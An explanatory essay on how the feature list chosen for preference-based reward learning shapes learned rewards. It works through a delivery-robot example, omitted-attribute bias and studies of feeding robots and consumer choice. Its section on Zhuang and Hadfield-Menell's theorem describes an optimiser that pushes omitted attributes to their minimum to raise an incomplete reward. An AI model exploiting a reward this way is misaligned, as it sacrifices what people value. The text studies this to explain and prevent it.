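# Choosing and checking the outcome features in preference-based reward learning

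## What outcome features are and how a reward is learned from them

Preference-based reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their choices between outcomes. An outcome is the result of an action, such as the path a robot takes, a patient receiving a kidney, or an answer from a language model. The methods produce a reward, a function that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Engineers then build or train a system to bring about outcomes with high numbers. In many of these methods, the designers first pick a handful of measured properties of the outcome, called features, and the reward can depend only on those.

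Suppose a small robot delivers parcels in a town. The quick route to most addresses follows a crowded shopping street, and the slower route follows back streets with few people. The robot's designers measure two features of each trip: its duration in minutes and the number of close passes (times the robot comes within one metre of a person).

| Route | Duration (minutes) | Close passes |
|---|---|---|
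| A, shopping street | 10 | 4 |
| B, back streets | 14 | 1 |

The feature set is the full list of features the learner may use, here just these two. Each feature has a weight, a number for how much the feature counts and in which direction. If φ(outcome) stands for the list of feature values and w for the list of weights, the usual reward is a weighted sum:

R(outcome) = w · φ(outcome) = (w₁ × duration) + (w₂ × close passes)

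With weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per close pass, route A scores −2.0 − 2.0 = −4.0 and route B scores −2.8 − 0.5 = −3.3, so B is better. Under these weights, avoiding one close pass is worth two and a half extra minutes.

People have supplied the list of features and let a program find the weights since at least Samuel (1959). *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes a program that was given "a redundant and incomplete list of parameters" and learned their signs and relative weights. After 8 or 10 hours of play, it could beat the person who wrote it. The rules of checkers still determined who had won, so a gap in the list could only make the program play worse. But when the reward itself is being learned, there is no outside score to reveal such a gap.

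Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to recover a reward from observed behaviour, and approximated the reward by a linear function for large problems. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert's reward was a linear combination of "known" features. Their running example was highway driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. They remarked that they could drive competently but were not confident they could write down the reward, by which they meant the weights on these features. They treated the list of features as given, and later robotics work often did the same. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during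 Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the standard setup as one where the robot has the features in advance and must learn which of them matter to the human.

These early methods learned from demonstrations. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used comparisons instead in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They reasoned that people find it hard to demonstrate some motions or to assign a numerical reward to a motion, and easier to choose the better of two.

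### From answers to weights

A comparison asks a person which of two outcomes is better. People do not answer like clockwork, least of all when the options are close, so the learner needs a rule that connects answers to rewards. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in reward:

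P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If two outcomes have equal rewards, the predicted probability of preferring either one is 50%. If one outcome's reward is higby 1, the predicted probability of preferring it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

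Suppose the delivery robot starts with a guess of −0.2 for both weights. Route A then scores −2.8 and route B −3.0, and the model predicts that a person will choose B 45% of the time. A resident chooses B.

One way to use the answer is to nudge the weights so that it becomes less surprising. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, fit weights in this spirit, by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answers, summed over all of them. For a linear reward, a single step of gradient descent on that loss has a simple form:

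change in w = step size × (1 − predicted chance of the answer) × (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

Route B takes four minutes longer than route A and has three fewer close passes. When a person chooses B, one update with a step size of 0.02 moves the weight on duration from −0.2 to −0.156 and the weight on close passes from −0.2 to −0.233. The predicted chance of choosing B rises from 45% to 52%.

The other common way is to keep a probability for every candidate set of weights and update it by Bayes' rule after each answer. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) did this for a driving task. Suppose there are only two candidates, the starting guess and a more cautious pair of weights with −0.5 on close passes, and the designers give them equal odds. The probability of choosing B is 67% under the cautious pair and 45% under the starting guess. One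 choice of B therefore raises the cautious pair's probability from 50% to 60%, and two more raise it to 77%.

In the gradient step, one answer moved both weights. The resident may mind minutes less than the guess implied or mind close passes more, and this comparison doesn't show which. A pair of routes that differ only in duration would help separate the two possibilities. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show only pairs that differ in at most two features, though they do so because they suspect such pairs are easier to judge.

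When two routes have identical features, their difference in reward is zero under every possible set of weights. The model therefore always predicts a 50% chance that the resident will choose either one, and the resident's answer doesn't change the weights. The underlying problem with a fixed list of features is that routes can differ in a way that matters to the resident but that nobody measured, and the learner then has no weight to adjust for that difference.

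### Why designers fix the list, and where

Designers accept the limitation partly to save questions. The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, so it helps to have few numbers to settle. For learning from demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng put the saving in a formula. With k features, the number of demonstrations that suffices to come within a margin ε of the expert's performance, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

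m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

where γ is the discount on future reward. Going from 10 features to 20 slightly more than doubles this figure. It is a guarantee of what is enough, and fewer may do in practice. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, describe the same trade-off from the other end: rewards with less structure need very large amounts of data.

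Recent experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues support this. They had language models write a short feature list from a description of the task, made up imaginary outcomes by drawing values for those features, and learned weights from comparisons between those outcomes. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, they then ran the same procedure on the 96 raw variables that the simulator reports. They scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of trajectories matched that of a known target reward, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On two targets, the short list scored 0.74 and 0.71, while the raw variables scored 0.44 and 0.07. The short list also needed far fewer comparisons than a neural network that learned from recorded trajectories.

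These results are good evidence about efficiency, but they only weakly support conclusions about whether a short list of features includes what people care about, because all the answers came from programs rather than people. An imaginary outcome in this method is also only a row of feature values, so even a human respondent could not have reacted to something the list left out.

A reward built from named features is also easier to interpret. A resident or a town council can read "one close pass equals two and a half minutes" and object to it. Katz and colleagues give ease of interpretation as a reason for learning rewards with few parameters. A reward that a neural network learns without named features contains no such statement for people to dispute.

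Similar lists are used for much more than delivery robots. Katz and colleagues wrote four features by hand for their simulated car: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading, and avoiding collisions. In a survey on moral choices, respondents may choose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, based on each patient's age, general health and drinking habits. Developers of language models may score an answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and combine the scores into a reward.

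The settings differ in what the respondent sees. Someone who watches a film of a robot's path sees the whole path, including whatever the designers did not measure, so an unlisted concern can affect the answer. A survey respondent sees only the listed facts about the two patients, so an unlisted concern usually doesn't affect the answer unless the respondent guesses at it from those facts.

Decision analysis, the discipline that helps people and organisations to structure hard choices, distinguishes between objectives and attributes, which reward learning tends not to separate. An objective is something the decision-maker wants, such as sparing pedestrians fright and injury. An attribute is a measure of how far an outcome achieves an objective, such as the number of close passes. Attributes correspond to the features in the formula for R. Objectives do not appear in the formula, but they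 are the reason for including each feature. A feature list can therefore leave out an objective or measure one badly. The designers of the delivery robot may never have thought of noise, or they may have thought of fright but measured it badly, since a robot that shoots past at a distance of a metre and a half frightens people without registering a close pass.

### When a feature set is complete

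A feature set is complete, for a given person and a given range of outcomes X, if any two outcomes in X with equal features are equally good to that person:

for all x and y in X: if φ(x) = φ(y), then the person is indifferent between x and y

If a numerical function u represents the person's own ranking, this means that u(x) = g(φ(x)) for some function g, so the features are enough to determine how good the outcome is.

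The definition doesn't require g to be a weighted sum. A resident might not mind the first close pass but find the tenth intolerable. Duration and close passes could still be a complete set for this resident, but every linear reward over them would be wrong. An experiment by Katz and colleagues may be an example. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons between simulated car trajectories, and then 75 more that served as a test. Adding one feature that a small neural network learned from the answers improved prediction for 14 of the 15, by 2% to 21%. The network's basic inputs were the car's sideways position, heading and speed and its distance from the other car, which are much the same quantities that the four hand-written features already used. At least part of the gain therefore probably came from using those quantities in a better formula, and the gain doesn't prove that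 the hand-written features had missed something.

A list of features can be complete only relative to a particular person. If one resident cares only about speed and safety, the two-feature list may be complete for that resident but incomplete for a neighbour who works nights and minds the noise of the motor at noon.

Whether a feature list is complete also depends on the range of outcomes. In a flat town, the duration of a trip might determine the robot's battery use almost exactly, so a list that includes duration can omit battery use even for a resident who cares about electricity. In a hilly district, two trips of equal duration can use very different amounts of power, so the same list is incomplete for that resident.

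Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a small simulated world to illustrate this problem. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths and avoiding grass. She writes a reward based on the terrain types she expects, and it works. Then the robot meets lava, which was in none of her test environments. If it takes her reward literally, it drives straight through. In another version, two sensors agree everywhere during design, so it makes no difference which one the reward relies on. In the new environment, one sensor reads some cells as grass and the other reads them as the target. Both failures came from a list of features that was adequate for every outcome the designer had seen, so success on those outcomes was no evidence about the rest.

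A nearly complete list of features can be good enough if the part of the reward it misses is small in every state. Abbeel and Ng considered a true reward equal to w · φ plus a leftover term, and showed that the learner's shortfall against the expert is at most proportional to the leftover's largest absolute value across all states. Because the bound depends on the worst state, a single patch of lava that the list omits is enough to make the bound useless.

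### Missing features, unsettled weights and noisy answers

A feature is missing when the person cares about something that the feature set neither contains nor determines. A feature is underspecified when it is in the set but the data have not settled its weight. Both problems can produce the same behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran some versions of their lava world in which the robot had an indicator for lava but no reason to give it a particular weight, and others in which the designer had built no such indicator. A robot that takes the reward at face value enters the lava in both. The remedies differ because further comparisons can settle the weight of a feature in the set but can't add a missing one.

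The data may leave a weight open because the outcomes never varied in the relevant way, or because the person was attending to something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a table, concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and lets it pass a laptop at all sorts of distances. They model the chance of a demonstrated path as

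P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(path))

where βᵢ is the care the person gives to feature i. The weight and the care enter only as a product. If the product is close to zero, the demonstrations cannot show whether the person is indifferent to the laptop (wᵢ near zero) or was not paying attention to it (βᵢ near zero). The practical answer is to ask. Their method looks for features whose values vary widely across demonstrations, tells the person which ones are unclear, and requests new demonstrations that take them into account.

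A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Twelve participants answered ten comparisons per task. Discarding what the earlier teaching implied about the neglected feature significantly improved the learned reward, and so did telling participants which feature to attend to. The experimenters had told everyone which four features mattered, and all four were on the robot's list, so the study tests only how to determine the uncertain weight of a known feature, not how to find a missing one.

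A third possibility is that the list and the weights are fine but the assumed rule for how people choose is wrong. Bradley–Terry assumes that people make most of their mistakes when rewards are close, but real respondents may instead get tired or favour whichever option they saw first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be limiting and also try a rule that allows no error, so every answer must agree with the weights. Under that rule, no weights fit if two answers contradict each other.

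This last problem is hard to distinguish from a missing feature. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries cups close to the table, when distance from the table is not among the robot's features. Earlier methods treated each push as evidence about which of the available rewards was right, and did not allow for the possibility that none was. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate, along with the weights, how closely the person's input fits any reward it can express. If the input fits all of them poorly, that suggests a feature is missing. They concede that this check can fail to detect a missing feature, because some available reward may fit the input tolerably well and the robot may then treat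 the remaining gap as slight noise in the person's behaviour.

The delivery robot can have the same problem. Suppose a resident always rejects a route that crosses a lawn and otherwise always prefers the calmer route, but lawn crossings are not on the feature list. In ten comparisons between routes with the feature values of A and B, where B is calmer, the resident picks B six times and picks A the four times that B crosses a lawn. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts B's reward about 0.4 above A's, which describes someone who mildly prefers calm routes and chooses inconsistently, even though the resident followed the same rule every time. If lawn crossings also happen mostly on long routes, part of the dislike will end up in the weight on duration, an error that statisticians who study choice call omitted-attribute bias. A resident who clicked almost at random could also have picked B six times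 out of ten, and the feature values and answers alone would not distinguish the two residents.

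## How a fixed feature list carries the designer's values into the reward

The resident who rejected every route across a lawn could answer a thousand comparisons, and the learned reward would still give lawns no weight, because the robot's designers had fixed a feature list without lawns before the first question. They may never have thought about lawns, but by omitting them they ensured that crossing one makes a route neither better nor worse under any reward the robot can learn.

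A reward over duration and close passes is the same function as a reward over duration, close passes and lawn crossings with the lawn-crossing weight fixed at zero. For a learner that updates by Bayes' rule, fixing the weight at zero means giving every other value a prior probability of zero. Each answer multiplies a candidate value's probability by how well that value predicted the answer, so a probability of zero stays at zero. A learner that takes gradient steps has no lawn-crossing weight to adjust. In both cases, more answers can't correct the zero weight the way they could correct an ordinary bad guess.

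Leaving lawns off the feature list gives them a weight of zero, which is also a strong judgement about trade-offs. If the robot prefers shorter trips at all, it will cross twenty lawns to save one second. If a designer proposed that rule in public, people would recognise it as a value judgement and argue with it. The omission builds the same rule into the robot without anyone having to propose it.

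Recent methods are more flexible about where the features come from. Merker and colleagues allow an engineer to write them, a program to learn them, or a language model to generate them from a description of the task. But they still assume that a candidate list exists before the preference questions start. If a language model wrote the list, its output and whoever accepted it determined which features could count toward the reward.

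### Definitions, ranges and splits

Even when the list includes a concern, the reward may reflect the designer's definition of it. If the delivery robot's designers had set the threshold for a close pass at a metre and a half, the same answers would have produced a different reward.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that the way a feature was defined caused a problem for a simulated robot that feeds a person from a spoon. The reward's inputs included the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth. Most training paths approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference and the plain distance shrink together. The learned reward predicted 97.6% of unseen comparisons correctly, but it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. A robot trained on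 it fed the person successfully in 60% of trials, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

In another of their tasks, the robot had to scratch an itch. A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right spot, had moved far enough since the last contact, and pressed no harder than a set maximum force. Reward learning failed when it had only the raw positions and forces, even with a larger dataset and network. Performance improved drastically once they added one yes-or-no feature, "scratched". The improvement is a good argument for features that people define, but somebody has to choose the maximum force, and the person with the itch may disagree with the choice.

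Ranges matter because designers often rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 over the values they expect. Suppose they expect 0 to 10 close passes and start the learner with equal weights on close passes and trip time. One close pass then initially counts as much as 2 minutes of trip time if they expect trips of 5 to 25 minutes, but as much as 6 minutes if they expect trips of 5 to 65 minutes.

Splitting a concern has a similar effect. Take a learner whose weights measure importance, can't be negative and add up to 1, and suppose that it treats every such combination as equally likely at the start. With one feature for duration and one for safety, the expected share of safety is one half. If the designers replace the safety feature with close passes, sudden stops and kerb crossings, the expected share of safety rises to three quarters before anyone has answered a question. (Splitting can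 also change how people themselves weigh a concern, which decision analysts have studied separately.)

Enough informative answers will outweigh a starting guess that came from a range or a split. But studies with real people often collect few answers (Merker and colleagues collected ten per task), so the starting guess may still affect the result.

### Is the list only a technical simplification?

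A designer may object that leaving lawns out of the feature list had nothing to do with values, because every model leaves things out, the team had no lawn sensor, and nobody decided that lawns were unimportant.

This is a fair account of the designer's motives, and some omissions are harmless. Leaving out lawn crossings does no harm if the available routes never differ in them, if the listed features determine them, or if nobody affected cares about them. An engineer can use maps and logs to check how routes differ and whether duration predicts lawn crossings. Whether residents care is a question about their values, and the missing sensor is irrelevant to it, but a robot without the feature behaves as if they don't care.

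A more ambitious reply is to drop the list and train a neural network on raw data. This removes some of the designer's choices, but the designer still decides what to include in the input, and Tien and colleagues count that decision among the things that can make preference learning go wrong.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) assume that some set of underlying features of the prompt and response determines the reward for a language model. They call this assumption latent sufficiency, and it is close to what a complete feature set means for robots. They think it implausible that anyone could list all of those features and label every example with them. The alternative is to let the network find features by itself, but it may then learn features such as length or formatting that merely accompany good answers.

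The algebra of choice models shows that dropping safety from the feature list can greatly change the weight on speed, and can even change its sign. A short list is therefore not always just a less detailed description of the same preferences. If it were, dropping safety would make predictions less accurate but leave the weight on speed roughly the same.

### Omitted-attribute bias, step by step

Suppose a resident's true utility is speed + 2 × safety. For each pair of routes A and B, let x be the difference in speed and z the difference in safety, both standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume that both are normally distributed and that their correlation across the pairs shown is −0.8, so that faster routes are mostly less safe, as on the crowded shopping street. With σ standing for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, the resident chooses A with probability

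P(A preferred to B) = σ(x + 2z)

The designers give the learner speed only. To see what weight it will find, split the safety difference into a part that speed predicts and a remainder v that has nothing to do with speed:

z = −0.8x + v, where v has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

Substituting this into the utility difference gives

x + 2z = x − 1.6x + 2v = −0.6x + 2v

The learner has no data on v, so 2v acts as noise with variance 2² × 0.36 = 1.44. With enough answers, the learner will fit the average of σ(−0.6x + 2v) over that noise.

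No exact formula exists for the average of a logistic curve over normal noise, but a good approximation does, and *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives a short derivation. The cumulative normal curve, Φ, has almost the same shape as the logistic curve. At zero the logistic curve has slope 1/4 and Φ has slope 1/√(2π), so Φ(√(π/8) × y) has the same slope there as σ(y). Averaging Φ over normal noise produces Φ again, only stretched out. Swapping the logistic curve for Φ, averaging, and swapping back gives, for noise with variance V,

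average of σ(m + noise) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πV/8))

With m = −0.6x and V = 1.44, the weight the learner finds is

weight on speed ≈ (1 − 1.6) / √(1 + π × 1.44/8) = −0.6 / 1.25 ≈ −0.48

In the numerator, the 1 is the resident's true weight on speed, and the −1.6 is what safety contributes through its correlation with speed (2 × −0.8). The square root reflects the part of safety that speed doesn't predict. It pulls the estimated weight towards zero, because choices that depend on something outside the data look partly random.

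The same formula gives very different weights on speed for the same resident, depending only on which pairs of routes the designers happened to show:

| Correlation of speed and safety in the pairs shown | Weight found for speed (true weight +1) |
|---|---|
| +0.8 | 2.08 |
| 0 | 0.62 |
| −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.48 |

Statisticians know both effects well. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (Matthews and Badi, 2014) derives a general version of the formula for any number of listed and omitted variables. It uses a constant of 0.346 instead of π/8 ≈ 0.393, which makes the weight in this example −0.49. The paper also compares its approximation for the estimated effect of a treatment with fits to simulated samples of two million. In the case most like this one, with one listed variable, one omitted variable and a weight of 2 on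 each, the formula gave 0.350 and the simulation 0.347. In other cases the two differed by up to about 7%.

The row for a correlation of zero surprises many people who learned statistics on linear regression, where leaving out an unrelated variable does not bias the other coefficients. Mood (2009), in *Logistic Regression*, showed sociologists that in logistic models the omission shrinks them toward zero. In simulations with a true weight of 1 on the listed variable and an unrelated omitted variable with a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2, the average estimates were 0.95, 0.84 and 0.61. The π/8 approximation gives 0.95, 0.85 and 0.62. When the omitted variable is unrelated to everything on the list, the remaining weights keep their direction and order of importance, and the resident only looks less decisive than they are. Omitting a correlated variable is more serious because it can reverse the sign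 of a weight.

### When the correlation changes

As long as speed and safety stay correlated at −0.8, a weight of −0.48 on speed is sensible for a reward that uses speed alone, because the resident truly prefers the slower of two routes about 65% of the time. A designer who tested the reward on new pairs of the same kind would find that it worked about as well as it had in training.

If the robot moves to a district with wide cycle paths, where fast routes are no less safe than slow ones (a correlation of zero between speed and safety), the same reward picks the truly better route about 35% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. If fast routes are safer, with a correlation of +0.8, the figure falls to about 14%. When two routes are equally safe, the robot always takes the slower one, although the resident has never wanted a slower delivery for its own sake.

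More answers from the first district would not have helped, because they would only have settled the weight more firmly at −0.48. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports a related result for inaccurate features. A program generated the answers from accurate features, and the learner fitted its weights to inaccurate versions of them. Extra comparisons reduced the statistical error but not the error that came from the features.

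A learned reward can become less accurate when the correlation between features changes after training, even if no relevant feature is missing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained language-model rewards on pairs of responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the preferences from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and they varied the correlation between the two scores in training. On new pairs with the same correlation as in training, accuracy varied little with that correlation (69.3% at 0 and 67.6% at 0.9). On pairs where the correlation was negative, accuracy was 64.5% after training at 0 and 57.8% after training at 0.9. The correlation is 0.63 across the whole public dataset they used, so correlated scores are ordinary in such data.

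In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red. A standard learner working from images predicted 83% of comparisons correctly with the training colours and 17% after the experimenters swapped them. In a version of the tasks without images, increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task helped standard methods only marginally. A learner that also received a reason with each answer ("the cube is larger") reached 91% on the swapped cubes. Programs supplied both the answers and the reasons, and real people's reasons would be messier.

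In both experiments the learner had access to what determined the answers, so data that broke the correlation could in principle have corrected its error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say this about their own result, which they regard as a statistical problem that unlimited data would resolve. If the deciding factor isn't on the feature list, varied data can still remove the false weight on speed, but it can't add the missing weight on safety.

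### Hiding the food from a feeding robot

Tien and colleagues used their feeding robot to test the effect of omitting features. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, the size of the robot's movements, how much food ended up in the mouth or on the floor, and several measures of comfort, such as the force on the person. They generated paths by adding varying amounts of random action to a skilled policy, then used the true reward to label pairs of paths with preferences. They fitted a small neural network to these labels and trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. They compared a version in which the network received every feature that determined the preferences with one in which it received no information about the food.

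| Reward used for training | Information about the food | True reward earned | Successful feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | Available | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned from preferences | Hidden | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| True reward | Hidden from the policy | 128.9 | 99.0% |

The last row shows that a robot that gets no information about the food can still learn to feed someone almost perfectly if its reward depends on the food. The failure therefore came from leaving that information out of the reward, rather than out of the robot's inputs.

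The robot failed in the way omitted-attribute bias would suggest. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The experimenters examined which inputs affected the learned reward and found more weight on one component of the distance between spoon and mouth. They also found more weight on one joint angle and two components of the robot's action, all irrelevant to the true reward. The reward learned with the food visible had a similar weight on distance, so the weight on the irrelevant inputs is clearer evidence that the learned reward shifted.

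On a standard index where 0 means equivalent, the distance between the learned and true rewards on the training paths was 0.68 with the food hidden and 0.17 with it visible. A designer who saw the 0.68 would have noticed that something was wrong before the robot spilled anything, but computing the distance requires the true reward, which nobody has when the preferences come from people.

The averages come from three training runs on a simulated task, with a program in place of the person. This setup makes the cause of the failure unusually clear, but the experiment doesn't measure how often designers leave out something as central as the food.

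### People answer more consistently when they are told less

In the derivation, an incomplete feature list can be detected to some extent because it makes the resident's answers look somewhat erratic. The resident knows how safe each route is, and the learner lacks that information. In many surveys, though, respondents see only the listed facts, so an incomplete list can make their answers look more consistent.

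Islam, Louviere and Burke (2007), in *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments*, asked marketing students whether they would buy various delivered pizzas and packaged juices. The descriptions always included brand and price, and for juice, the type. Seven other attributes of each product could be included or left out. For pizza, these were crust, number of toppings, delivery time, free delivery, garlic bread, chicken wings and salad. For juice, they were whether it was fresh or from concentrate, the percentage of real juice, number of packs, vitamin C, sugar, calcium and packaging. The researchers chose 32 combinations of these attributes, balanced so that each attribute appeared equally often, and assigned 18 students to each combination. Every student judged 32 descriptions, one at a time. The descriptions did not indicate when an attribute had been left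 out.

Their model estimated separately how attractive the products were on average and how variable the choices were. Leaving out any one of the seven pizza attributes made choices significantly more consistent. For juice, the effect was clear for four of the seven attributes: the percentage of real juice, the number of packs, sugar and packaging. Some of this consistency may reflect agreement between people more than steadiness within each person, because the model doesn't separate the two and leaving out an attribute such as crust also removes students' disagreements about it.

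For pizza, leaving attributes out had no significant effect on average willingness to buy once the model allowed for the change in variability. A rival model that explained the variability by differences in people's tastes did show effects for crust and salad. For juice, students were more willing to buy when the description left out the number of packs, the sugar or the packaging, and less willing when it left out the percentage of real juice.

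Islam and colleagues suspect that the levels they chose explain some of these differences. The delivery times they listed were 10, 20, 30 or 40 minutes. In the raw figures, students accepted 58.7% of the pizzas with no delivery time listed and 55.3% of those with one, perhaps because they assumed a real pizza would arrive sooner than the experiment's average. If so, the range a researcher picks for an attribute affects how leaving it out changes people's choices.

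In reward learning, consistent answers are not evidence that the feature list is complete. A designer who cuts items from a questionnaire until the answers are consistent may be removing what people would have disagreed about or found hard to weigh.

Research on consumers gives little reason to count on respondents to object when something important is missing. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, summarise earlier work as showing that consumers are often insensitive to missing information and so form strong opinions on weak evidence. Islam and colleagues similarly suggest that their students may have reasoned that "what I don't know probably won't hurt me".

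Even people who know that information is missing may not treat it as a problem. In *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, Kivetz and Simonson (2000) studied about 3,000 people recruited at an airport and a science museum. They told respondents that some information might be missing and marked the gaps. In one problem, people chose between pairs of health clubs. Each pair had one attribute with values for both clubs and two with a value for only one club. People gave more weight to the attribute with both values and tended to interpret the gaps in favour of the club that was better on it. Because this shared attribute changed from pair to pair, people could prefer club A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can reproduce such a cycle, which results from the researchers' choice of what to show.

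A feature list usually doesn't mark what it leaves out, so its omissions should be harder to spot than those in the health club problem. How a question is asked may help somewhat. Islam and colleagues cite a review that found people are more sensitive to missing information when they compare options than when they judge them one at a time. Pfeiffer and colleagues found that people noticed omissions without prompting more often when a decision was near in time or when they were thinking concretely, and that their evaluations then became more moderate.

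## What a missing feature costs

Leaving lawn crossings off the list does no harm if all the available routes have the same number of them, but other omissions can do unlimited harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when the harm is unlimited, using a model of a robot that keeps increasing an incomplete reward forever. Decision analysts have removed objectives from real decisions and measured how much worse the choices became, and the losses varied widely.

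### Optimising an incomplete reward without limit

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person's utility increases with each of L attributes of the world. The reward depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, and increases with each of them. Increasing any attribute uses resources, and a state of the world is possible only if the total resources it uses stay within a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and increases the reward as much as it can.

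If the robot settles in some state, every attribute missing from the reward must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one that the reward includes, and earn a higher reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this may not be a bad result, since the lowest value can be tolerable.

Their main theorem covers the cases where it is not. The theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, then for any u, optimising the incomplete reward eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, the robot can push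 at least one incomplete reward to its limit while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

The proof uses the same exchange of resources. The set of states with utility of at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest reward. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly to raise a listed one, which takes the reward above that maximum. Whatever search method it uses, a robot that keeps increasing the reward must eventually pass the maximum, and from then on utility is below u.

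Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, it holds if the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows. Without diminishing returns, omitting a feature can be harmless. Suppose a resident's utility is speed plus safety, and the robot has ten units to split between them. A robot rewarded only for speed puts all ten units into speed, and utility is still ten.

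Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, and it does so whichever two attributes they reward. The loss is milder in this example than in the theorem. An even split gives a utility of 20, and the state with the highest reward gives 14.1. Utility falls no further because the limit applies to the squares, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

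The model also assumes that every omitted attribute competes with the listed ones for resources. A resident may care about the robot's colour, but changing colour wouldn't help the robot deliver faster, so leaving colour out of the reward gives the robot no reason to change it.

### Removing objectives from real decisions

In *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Kusumastuti and John (2024) took decision analyses from fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management, and compared each full model with versions that used only some of its objectives. They checked whether the shorter version picked the same top option, how much value its choice lost, and how well its ranking agreed with the full one. The damage from leaving out objectives was "highly variable" and depended mainly on three factors.

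The harm from omitting a feature depends partly on how it correlates with the features in the reward. An agent rewarded only for speed will usually choose safe routes if fast routes tend to be safe, but dangerous ones if fast routes tend to be dangerous.

The loss from a missing feature also depends on how closely the alternatives compete and how widely they differ. A route that beats the others on nearly everything will still win after the designers drop an objective. When several routes are almost equally good, dropping an objective can easily change the winner, but the new winner is not much worse. Large losses occur only when the options are far apart on the missing attribute.

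The remaining factor is how unequal the weights are. When a few objectives have most of the weight, leaving out a low-weight one hardly matters, but leaving out the heaviest can ruin the choice. When the weights are equal, no objective can safely be dropped as unimportant.

*Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) explains why attributes are often negatively correlated in hard decisions. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Sensible people discard dominated options, and among those that remain, a gain on one attribute means a loss on another. McClelland modelled typical sets of undominated options with two attributes and found correlations between −0.73, for a very weak trade-off, and −1. Real decisions fell in the same range. Quality and low price had a correlation of −0.87 among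 eight undominated cars, and stopping power and avoiding serious injury had a correlation of −0.98 among types of handgun ammunition the Denver police were considering. If the delivery robot's engineers remove every route that is both slow and dangerous, speed and safety will conflict among the remaining routes.

Barron and Kleinmuntz (1986) and Barron (1987) simulated this unfavourable case with 15 American cities rated on nine equally weighted attributes, including climate, housing, crime and education. Nearly all the cities were undominated. Loss ranged from 0, when the shorter list of attributes picked the truly best city, to 1, when it picked the worst. Using fewer than nine attributes could raise the loss substantially. The researchers concluded that an indirect measure of an important attribute is better than none.

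### When a short list is enough

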